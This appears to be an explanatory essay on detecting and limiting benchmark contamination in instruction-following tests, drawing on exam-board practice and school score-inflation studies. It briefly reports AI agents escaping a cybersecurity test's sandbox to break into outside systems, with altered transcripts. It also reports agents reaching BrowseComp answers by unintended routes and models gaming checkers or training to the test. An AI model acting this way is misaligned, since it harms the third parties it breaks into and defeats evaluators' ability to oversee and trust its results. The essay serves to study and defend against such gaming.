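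*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. Keeping items private prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't help if the builder took the items from material that was already public, as with WildIFEval. The paper also counts new items as contaminated if they follow a familiar pattern. In instruction following, that pattern is usually a constraint type, and training a model to satisfy that type is training to the test.

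A model with web search can look up a benchmark's answers during the test, so the same benchmark can be clean in a run without internet access and contaminated in a run with it. The benchmark's builder can't guarantee that every later run is clean, so whoever reports a score has to say what the model could access. Few do so in full. In an audit of 41 model releases and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found none that addressed all five of their types of contamination. Their coders often disagreed about individual documents, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

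### Why instruction following is unusual

GPQA is a multiple-choice science test, so a model that has memorized the right option for a question can answer it correctly without knowing any science. Most instruction-following items have no single right answer to memorize. If a landlord asks for a note about the water, many different notes would be acceptable, and a model that has seen the request before still has to write one. Practice at keeping to word limits helps it more than having seen the request, regardless of which prompts it practiced on.

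A developer could still benefit from leaked prompts by training a model on them, with the checker's verdict as the reward, until the model reliably produced passing responses. But training on new prompts with the same constraint types could provide much of the same benefit.

Experiments on other kinds of test suggest that training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise scores on the rest, though by widely varying amounts. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split several benchmarks in half and trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of one half. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the puzzles it had trained on and to 87% on those it hadn't. Rephrased copies raised accuracy about as much as exact ones. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, exact copies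 raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the trained half but only 2.4 points on the other half.

Seeing a particular item therefore mattered a lot on MBPP and hardly at all on MuSR. Instruction-following tests built from a few dozen templates are probably more like MuSR, though Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test any. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the MuSR gain may have come from imitating its approach.

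They also tested a more realistic level of contamination, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rephrased MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than the same models trained without the puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the version trained without the puzzles got worse during training.

A detector that looks only for memorized prompts could find no contamination in an instruction-following model whose score rose sharply because of its training. A positive result is also harder to interpret than on GPQA, because a model may have seen a prompt without gaining much from it.

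### Searching the training data

The available methods differ in what the tester needs and in what they can detect.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Items copied nearly word for word |
| Embedding search | The training data and a lot of computing time | Rephrased items |
| Canary string | A marker placed in the test's files before release | Training on the marked files |
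| Completion probe | Ordinary access to the model | Memorized wording |
| Order test | The probabilities the model gives to words | Training on the test file in its published order |
| Likelihood test | The same probabilities | Text that the model finds unusually predictable |
| Fresh equivalents | New items and reference models | A score that doesn't carry over to new items |

Text overlap is the oldest and easiest check. A program looks for long runs of words or characters that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Developers still routinely remove test material from training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for an agent that works in a computer terminal.

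Such filters miss most rephrased items. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the methods described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with several standard ones, on pairs of programming problems they had confirmed to be the same problem in different words. Of the pairs drawn from CodeForces, a collection of competition problems, the best single method removed 6.5% and all the methods together removed 10.9%. Together they removed only 0.6% of the pairs from MBPP, another set of programming problems. Filters can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data, but one of the model's training sets still contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test on which they reported results. They have since fixed the error.

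Instruction-following prompts can also cause false alarms. Thousands of unrelated requests contain a phrase like "Your answer must contain at least", so a short match is weak evidence that the test leaked. Requiring a longer match reduces false alarms but misses more leaked prompts whose wording has changed slightly.

Embedding search compares meanings instead of strings. A program finds the training examples whose embeddings are most similar to each test item's. Spiesberger and colleagues processed about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data this way, which took two days on eight specialised chips. They then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were real duplicates. The model found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems.

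The second step is essential because similar texts are not always duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), only 60% to 85% were duplicates. Training on similar examples that were not duplicates didn't improve scores. However, the judge missed some duplicates, including 30% of one kind in a human-labelled sample.

Embeddings probably capture a prompt's topic better than its constraints. A 100-word note about water and a 100-word recipe for soup share a constraint type but little else. An embedding search might find a rephrased version of the landlord's request but miss thousands of other prompts that train the same skill.

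### Looking for traces in the model

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a builder puts in a test's files before publishing them. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data. If a model later reproduces the string, the filtering has failed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character string. A program searches a model's output for exact matches, then for near matches with small changes, such as a wrong letter or an added space.

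AgentFairBench uses the same canary string in its public files and on every item of an unpublished set. A match could therefore come from either source, unless the developer can show that the model never trained on the public files. A separate string for the unpublished items would remove the ambiguity. Canary strings are also easily lost. Someone who copies 20 prompts into a blog post may omit the string, and a model that rewrites the prompts will almost certainly drop it. If a model doesn't reproduce the string, that is only weak evidence that it never saw the items.

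In a completion probe, the tester gives the model the beginning of an item and asks for the rest. This works with ordinary chat access, but the tester has to choose a detail that the model couldn't guess. Any model might continue an essay prompt with a word limit, but a model that was shown IFEval's question about the first artificial ice rink and supplied the limit of 487 words would give much stronger evidence of contamination. A failed probe is weak evidence against contamination, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, or may refuse to try.

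Order tests, which Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023, use the order of items in a test file to detect contamination. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then to the same items in random orders. A model that never saw the file has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than all of 99 shuffled ones.

That calculation holds only if the published order was arbitrary. If the builder sorted the prompts by constraint type, a model might assign that order a higher probability just because neighbouring prompts resemble each other. The builder can avoid this by shuffling the prompts before release, but the test will still miss contamination if the model's developer reshuffled or rephrased them before training. The test also requires probabilities that few commercial services provide.

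Likelihood tests need the same kind of access but work on single texts. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the log-probabilities of the least predictable words in a text, for example the lowest 20%. A memorized text usually contains fewer improbable words than an ordinary one. In the ice rink prompt, "487" should have a low probability if the model was never trained on the prompt. But instruction-following prompts also contain many stock phrases, which are predictable whether or not the model was trained on that prompt.

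### How reliable the statistical tests are

These methods looked promising on models with simple, fully public training data, but later assessments are less encouraging. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, reports that Min-K% and its successor detect exact copies well but do worse on paraphrases. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that likelihood tests and similar methods could partly detect contaminated training at first, but further reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence.

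Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three newer methods on 25 models. For most of the trials they knew which data the models had trained on, so they could check the results. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were right, while random guessing would get about half right.

LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak likelihood signals to test whether a suspect set of texts is more familiar to a model than a reference set it has never seen. The method worked well when the two sets were random halves of the same kind of text. But with OLMo 2, an earlier open model, it wrongly indicated training on two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. It used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set for its training questions, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty or style. The same error could arise if a builder compared old instruction-following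 prompts with new ones by different writers.

Another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a small model write the reference set. When the model was trained on about 2,000 documents, its writing was so easy to tell from the real text that the comparison was useless. Training it on far more text raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method is therefore a poor fit for tests like IFEval, which has only 541 short prompts.

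The third method, CoDeC, shows a model one item from a dataset and measures whether this makes another item from the same dataset easier to predict. The example should help if the dataset is new to the model, but do little if the model has already learned the dataset's style. In one set of 32 trials, CoDeC reported contamination every time, even though the model had not trained on the data in half of them. CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text, so it could flag an instruction-following evaluation simply because the model has trained on many prompts with word limits.

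Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results, and they didn't test free-form writing. They still conclude that statistical tests can't replace a record of what a model trained on. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a detector can't rule out future contamination, and recommends recording the detector's false alarm rate and the time between a test's release and a model's training cutoff.

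### Comparing published items with fresh ones

A tester can check whether a model's score carries over to new items, without having to determine what the model remembers. In 2024 researchers did this with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular test from 2021. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

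Suppose the builder of the invented chat test published 250 prompts a year ago and now writes 250 fresh ones to the same blueprint. A model passes 90% of the published prompts and 82% of the fresh ones, a gap of 8 points. The two sets contain different prompts, so their error variances add:

standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10/250 + 0.82 × 0.18/250) = 3.1 points

The 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 14 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the fresh prompts may be harder. To check, the builder runs several reference models that finished training before the first 250 prompts came out. They score 2 points lower on the fresh prompts, with a standard error of 1 point. The excess gap is then 8 − 2 = 6 points, with a standard error of √(3.08² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 points. Its 95% interval is about −0.4 to 12.4 points, which suggests contamination but doesn't establish it.

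The builder would need about 660 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of 6 points, assuming the reference gap stays equally precise. The calculation also treats the two gaps as independent. Since all the models answer the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt could give a somewhat narrower interval.

ConStat, another method from 2024, formalises the use of reference models. It fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the suspect test from its score on a comparison test. It then checks whether the suspect model beats that prediction by more than chance would explain. Clean reference models are hard to find. Models that predate the test are usually weaker, and a prompt that is slightly harder for a weak model may be no harder for a strong one. Newer models may have been trained on the same leaked items, which would hide the suspect model's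 excess score.

The comparison also depends on which fresh items are used. New prompts with different constraint types may be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination. If they use the same types, training to the test raises both scores, so the gap between them can miss it. In the experiment with exact copies of MuSR puzzles, training added more than 20 points to each score, but the gap between trained and untrained puzzles was only 0.6 points, which would have suggested no contamination.

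### How exam boards detect leaked questions

Exam boards use similar comparisons because candidates memorize questions and share them. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerized GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. The employees memorized enough questions to show that later candidates could have learned them in advance.

An exam board that reuses questions can track how hard each one is. If a question becomes much easier while candidates do no better on the rest of the exam, the question has probably leaked. The board can also look for candidates who do far better on old questions than on new ones. If the exam is taken on a computer, the board can record response times, since a candidate who correctly solves a long problem in five seconds may have known the answer beforehand. Boards tend to treat such patterns as reasons to investigate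 or offer a retest, because an honest candidate may have studied the right topic or guessed luckily.

Exam boards have an advantage over testers of language models. Thousands of people take the same exam and most of them haven't seen the questions, so the board knows how hard each question should be. Testers have far fewer leading models to compare, and the developers of those models collect text from many of the same websites. But testers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, and they can search all the training data of a fully open model.

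Response times have no simple counterpart for models, because a model can write out a long chain of reasoning for an answer it already knows. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found that written reasoning can hide memorization, and looked for contamination by cutting the reasoning off. This method suits mathematics better than instruction following, because a model may be able to write a 90-word note without reasoning first, even if it has never seen the request.

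### Cases from 2026

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large set of completion probes. GPT-5 questioned three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task. Because GPT-5 had the correct fixes, a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

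Each of the three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the exact code change, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These details were too specific to guess, so the models must have seen some of the material.

OpenAI also had a less direct clue in GPT-5.2's solutions to 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. In one of them, the scoring program required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Testers of instruction following could look for the same sign in items whose checkers require something missing from the prompt. A model that keeps passing such items may have been trained on the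 items or their checkers.

The probes don't measure how many points the models gained from exposure. Faulty tasks make the scores even harder to interpret. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, because its probes had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, but it later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken.

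The March case concerned looked-up answers. In BrowseComp, models must find obscure facts on the web, so evaluators can't disconnect them from the internet. In a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and its tests, Anthropic reported that an improved detection program had flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found that five of 11 flagged answers remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

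The reruns showed how much the leaks had affected the score, at least for the answers that the program caught. For a single agent using Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead marked three flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 of the team's answers wrong would have lowered the team's score by almost 0.9 points. This method assumes that the model couldn't have found the answers without the leaks, while a rerun tests that assumption. But the earlier version of the program had missed these cases, so others may remain.

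Evaluators can't always rely on records of what a model did. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and an independent investigation found altered transcripts. Most instruction-following tests for chat assistants need no tools, so evaluators can rule out lookups by turning tools off. Tests of agents need closer supervision, especially if the checkers' code is public and an agent could read it.

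The other July case involved rephrased questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on the model Soofi S, describes how GPQA got into the model's training data. The developers had meant to include paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but its publishers had released the whole test under the default label "train". The developers' program selected data by that label, so it paraphrased the test questions in English and German and added them to the training data.

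The model's scores did not reveal the contamination. During the final part of its main training, its accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a sudden jump. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points over the same period. People outside the project found the paraphrased questions by reading the training data, which the developers had published. The developers then traced the error through their program and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks. They learned how the contamination had happened, but could not tell how much of the 11-point rise it had caused, because they had no version of the model trained without the leaked questions.

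The developers removed the GPQA results and now check every dataset against its original publication, which addresses the cause of the leak. They also screen their training data for word sequences that also appear in their tests, but this filter would probably not have caught the leak because the questions were paraphrased.

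## Keeping the test new after release

A test starts to lose its novelty as soon as its builder publishes it. The builder can't prevent this, but can plan before release how to replace the items and how to compare new scores with old ones.

### How IFBench aged

A builder may have less than a year before models saturate a new test. When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The main exception was OpenAI's o3, at 69.3%. The following month, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks new models, added IFBench to its overall index of model intelligence. The company removed it in June 2026 "due to saturation" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but still runs it on new models.

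By late November 2026, the three best scores on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Artificial Analysis uses 294 of the 300 prompts and runs each five times, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with those from 2025, but this difference in method is far too small to explain the rise. Grok 4.3's lead of 0.4 points is too small to be meaningful. If two models each pass 83% of 294 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.83 × 0.17/294), or 3.1 points. Pairing the results would reduce this, but not by enough to make the lead meaningful.

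The order at the top is also surprising. In June, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the company's overall index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A model that is well behind elsewhere may do well on IFBench because its developer trained on similar constraints, or because stronger models put the task ahead of an odd constraint, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

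Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, including IFEval. For each one they took the five best scores from a public leaderboard and compared the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

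These counts depend on how they calculated the standard error. They used the binomial formula, but replaced the number of items with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. They therefore treated MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as if it had about 22. Its top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With all 500 problems, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which they would class as low. When they recalculated the index with full test sizes, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

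Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those more than five years old compared with 43% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that included other properties, age and test size had the most consistent associations with saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

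Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Saturation did not differ significantly between benchmarks built from templates and the rest. This is mildly encouraging for builders who generate test items, but only 14 of the 60 benchmarks used templates.

### Whether private items help

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If chance alone decided which 29 benchmarks were saturated, all four private ones would be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index itself, which is more sensitive than a count, but with only four private benchmarks the study still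 had little chance of detecting an advantage.

Saturation is also different from contamination. Suppose the five best models all score 95% on a public test and 95% on a private one. Both tests are equally saturated, but the models could have practised only on the public test's items. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if a valid test shows that models have mastered a task. Builders keep items private so that a high score reflects skill at the task rather than practice on the items, and the saturation index doesn't distinguish between the two.

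### Five ways to renew the items

| Method | What the builder does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Keeps the prompts secret and runs the models | Outsiders can't check the items or reproduce the scores |
| Rotating forms | Writes several matching sets and uses one at a time | Several times as many items before release |
| Fresh items at fixed intervals | Writes a new set every few months | Continuing work, and new runs of every model |
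| Generation on demand | Has a program make a new set for each round of testing | Little human review, and difficulty that varies between sets |
| Published generator with private settings | Publishes the program but hides some of its inputs | Developers can generate unlimited practice material |

Builders of instruction-following tests have to hide more than builders of tests in some other fields. The builder of a physics test can publish the questions and hide the solutions, as with CritPt, which Artificial Analysis (2026) counts as held out. But anyone who reads "use at most 100 words" knows how to score the response, so the builder of an instruction-following test has to hide the whole prompt. Hiding the prompts makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers could discover IFEval's faulty checkers because its prompts and code were public. A builder with private items can ask a few outsiders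 to audit them in confidence and publish a small sample, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work. In September 2026 the company doubled the weight of private test sets in its index to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game.

*LiveBench*, a general benchmark with an instruction-following part, replaces all its questions every six months and delays publishing the newest ones. In the instruction-following part, the model must, for example, summarise or simplify a recent news article under constraints in IFEval's style. A model trained on IFEval's constraint types is therefore well prepared for every new edition, even though it has never seen the prompts.

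New questions haven't kept the best models' scores apart on LiveBench as a whole either. Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of 0.99, because the top five models scored within 1.09 points of each other. If the formula used all 1,000 questions, the index would still be about 0.70. The best models scored about 79%, so they had plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only for tests where the best models are also near the highest achievable score.

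Generating items on demand takes little effort once the program exists, but testing each model on a different set would lose the advantage of paired comparisons. The builder can instead generate one set for each round of testing, give it to all the models and store it in case someone disputes a result. People should still read a sample of the prompts to catch impossible ones.

The fifth method lets outsiders check more of the work. The builder publishes the program but hides the lists of topics and values, along with the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. After the round, the builder publishes them so that anyone can recreate the prompts. The builder can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the settings in advance, to show that nobody picked a convenient seed after seeing the results. However, a developer can run the public program with other settings and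 train on the output. Hiding a few constraint types entirely gives more protection than hiding values alone, because practice with a 60-word limit also helps with a 70-word one.

### Exposure control in computerized exams

Exam boards have long had to make a limited supply of questions last. A computerized adaptive exam selects each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, favoring questions that reveal the most about the candidate. Without a limit on how often each question appears, the exam would show a few questions to a large share of candidates, who could then pass them on.

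The exposure rate of a question is the share of candidates who see it. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter, who worked on adaptive testing for the US military, proposed a way to cap it. Suppose the cap is 20% and the program would choose a certain question for half of all candidates. Each time it does, it shows the question with a probability of 40% and otherwise gives the next-best one. This brings the exposure rate down to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The board works out these probabilities beforehand by simulating many exams. Scores become slightly less precise, because some candidates don't get the most informative question.

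Boards also control exposure through how they design the item pool, the stock of questions that exams draw from. The average exposure rate is the exam length divided by the pool size. If the builder of the invented chat test had a pool of 2,000 prompts and drew 500 at random for each form, the average rate would be 25%, and two forms would share about 125 prompts. The builder could avoid this overlap by dividing the pool into four separate forms that each follow the blueprint.

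These methods need some changes for language models. A human candidate remembers a few questions, but a developer that hosts its own model can log all 500 prompts from a single run. The builder should therefore count how many developers have received each prompt, not how many models have answered it. Limiting each prompt to a fifth of the developers would protect the pool, but models would then answer different prompts, so the builder couldn't make paired comparisons between them. The builder should usually send the same 500-prompt form to all developers at once and treat it as fully exposed afterwards. With a new form every quarter, the pool of 2,000 prompts lasts a year.

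The test's builder can run models with downloadable weights on its own computers without showing the prompts to anyone, so these models are useful for piloting a new form of the test before any developer sees it.

### Bringing the model to the data

A developer could also hand over its model, so that the test items never leave the tester. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme that works this way, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores.

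The first three tests use image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme started with those tests and results from one model, and aims eventually to have hundreds of tests and a leaderboard that reports uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* list language processing among the planned themes, so the programme could later include an instruction-following test. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

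Participation is voluntary, and it isn't clear that leading companies will hand over their most valuable models. Keeping the data closed doesn't make the results general. NIST warns in the FAQs against expecting performance on the current small set of tasks to match performance on new ones. A closed environment also wouldn't stop developers from training on the constraint types they expect in a test.

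### Comparing scores across versions

Scores on each new form may not be comparable with scores on the old ones. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. They fell because the new version included harder tests and left out some easier ones.

Exam boards use a process called linking to convert scores between forms of a test. It works only if the forms follow the same blueprint. If a new version covers different tasks, as version 4.0 did, no conversion can turn its score into the old one. Linking matters for finding out whether this year's models are better than last year's, but it is unnecessary for ranking models tested on the same form.

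The most direct method is to run the same reference models on both forms. People learn from taking a test, so exam boards can't easily do this, but a model with fixed weights doesn't change between runs. Suppose a group of reference models averages 80% on the old form of the invented test and 72% on the new one. The new form appears to be 8 points harder, so a new model that scores 78% on it would have scored about 86% on the old form.

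Adding 8 points doesn't work for scores near 100%, because a model with 95% on the new form would get 103%. It is better to convert the odds, the share of passes divided by the share of failures. The reference models' odds are 80/20, or 4, on the old form and 72/28, or 2.57, on the new one, so the odds are 1.56 times as high on the old form. Multiplying the new model's odds of 78/22, or 3.55, by this ratio gives 5.52, which is a score of 84.7%.

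| Score on the new form | Old-form score, adding 8 points | Old-form score, converting the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 60.9% |
| 72% | 80% | 80% |
| 78% | 86% | 84.7% |
| 90% | 98% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 103% | 96.7% |

The two methods agree closely near the reference models' average and diverge farther from it. Converting the odds assumes that the new form is harder by the same factor for every model. That assumption is riskier for a model much stronger than all the reference models, so the builder should include some strong models among them. Any error in the estimated difference between forms shifts all the converted scores in the same direction. This doesn't change the ranking on the new form, but it could create or hide a trend from one year to the next.

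Reference models need to remain available. Artificial Analysis twice had to replace a grading model that had been withdrawn. A builder who relies on hosted reference models could lose them in the same way, so models with downloadable weights are safer.

If the old models are no longer available, the builder can repeat some old prompts in the new form. Suppose the old models averaged 80% on both the old form and the 100 prompts the builder keeps. The new models average 90% on these 100 prompts and 78% on the fresh ones. The builder infers that the new models would average 90% on the whole old form, so the fresh prompts seem to be 12 points harder.

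But the shared prompts may have leaked. If exposure accounts for 4 of the 10 points by which the new models beat the old ones, the new models would average 86% on an unexposed old form, and the fresh prompts are only 8 points harder. The builder would then add 4 points too many to the scores and overstate progress. Exam boards call this kind of change in an item's difficulty "drift". They compare each shared item with the others and exclude from the link any that have become unusually easy or hard.

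Scoring can drift too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly while the ranking stayed largely the same. To tell scoring drift from a leak, the builder can save the reference models' old responses and score them again. Those responses can't have benefited from a leak, so any change in their scores comes from the checkers or the judge. If the scoring is stable but new models do much better on the shared prompts than on fresh ones of the same constraint types and similar difficulty, exposure to the shared prompts is the more likely explanation. Like any comparison of old and fresh prompts, this one can't detect training on the constraint types themselves.

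### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. For the invented 500-prompt test, the builder could write down four conditions.

The first is that the best five models stay too close to separate on two forms in a row. With 500 independent prompts, the test can reliably detect differences of about 6.3 points, so it can no longer rank the leaders if they are closer than that. The builder can add constraint types or harder prompts to separate them again. But a company that uses the test to see how well its assistant serves users has no reason to drop it just because the scores are high, since it can still use the test to catch an update that makes the assistant worse or to compare smaller and cheaper models.

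A test can also reach its ceiling well below 100% if some of its items are faulty. The builder should have people read every prompt that all the leading models fail. If most of these failures come from impossible requests, broken checkers or judging errors, further gains on the test would mean little, and the builder should repair or remove the faulty items before looking for harder ones.

If there is evidence that a form has leaked, the builder has a reason to retire it but can keep the blueprint, move to the next form, and link the scores on the two forms.

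When what people ask for changes, new items written to the old blueprint won't make the test representative again. To check for such a change, the builder can draw a new sample from the log each year and compare its mix with the blueprint. For example, if users now send mostly follow-up messages, a test in which 60% of prompts are opening messages no longer represents their requests. The builder then needs a new blueprint and should start a new series of scores. The builder can also publish the old prompts, checkers and responses at that point, so that other researchers can look for errors in the scores already reported.

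## Telling real gains from training to the test

When a new version of a model scores higher on a published test, it may follow instructions better in general, or it may just have been trained on the test's constraint types. New prompts with the same constraint types can't distinguish these explanations, because training on those types raises scores on the new prompts too. School testers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when US states and districts began to judge schools by their pupils' scores. They use "score inflation" to mean a rise in scores that exceeds the improvement in what pupils can do.

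### Score inflation in schools

Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991). The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers no longer had a reason to prepare pupils for it, so it could serve as an audit test, a second test of the same skill that nobody has prepared for.

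The scores are grade equivalents. The national average for these pupils was 3.7, and each 0.1 stands for about a month of school.

| Mathematics test | Year | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, given by the district | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, fourth year | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.8 |

The district's own results dropped when the test changed, then fully recovered. But on the old test, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. After the researchers updated the old test's national averages, the median school scored six months lower on it than on the new test.

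They also gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's testing. The scores matched to within a month, so pupils probably tried as hard on the researchers' tests as on the district's, and teachers probably hadn't drilled the exact questions, unless extra practice offset the effects of lower effort or drilling.

Another test covered the same content as the new one in different formats, such as open-ended questions. These formats are harder for everyone, so the researchers first measured the difference in two other districts and adjusted for it. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's test. They had scored almost the same on the parallel form as on the district's test, and a model may likewise score no lower on fresh prompts with familiar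 constraint types.

The reading results were less consistent. The median school did about equally well on the old and new tests in 1990, perhaps because its scores on the new one had hardly risen since 1987. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this research, calls the evidence thin and notes that the study names neither the district nor the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

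Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state's test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The national test measures similar skills, but schools rarely prepare for it. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that surveyed teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

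Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made the same comparison for Texas. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test, NAEP. Pupils improved on both tests, but by less than half as much on the national one. Klein and colleagues quote the testing researcher Robert Linn's caution that "divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". The two tests may cover different skills, and each may measure its own accurately.

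### Predictable tests and built-in audit items

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, attribute score inflation to content and formats that recur predictably across tests. They define an element's effective test weight as the partial derivative of the score with respect to performance on that element, or how much the score changes when only that element improves. On a test with 25 equally common constraint types, each type has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. If one of them, such as a ban on commas, makes up only 0.1% of the constraints in users' requests, practice on it raises the test score 40 times as much as it raises success across those requests.

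Preparation can inflate scores through reallocation or coaching. Reallocation means spending more time on tested material and less on the rest. A model trained heavily on word limits and little on tone may really be better at word limits, but its overall score no longer represents both skills. Coaching exploits details of the test that don't matter to the skill being measured. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book that told pupils to memorize the triangles 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers. A model could similarly learn to join words with hyphens because a checker splits text only at spaces, which would make even its score for word limits too high.

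Scores can be inflated even when a test covers the right content. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that this happens whenever preparation draws attention away from other material that matters for the conclusion drawn from the scores.

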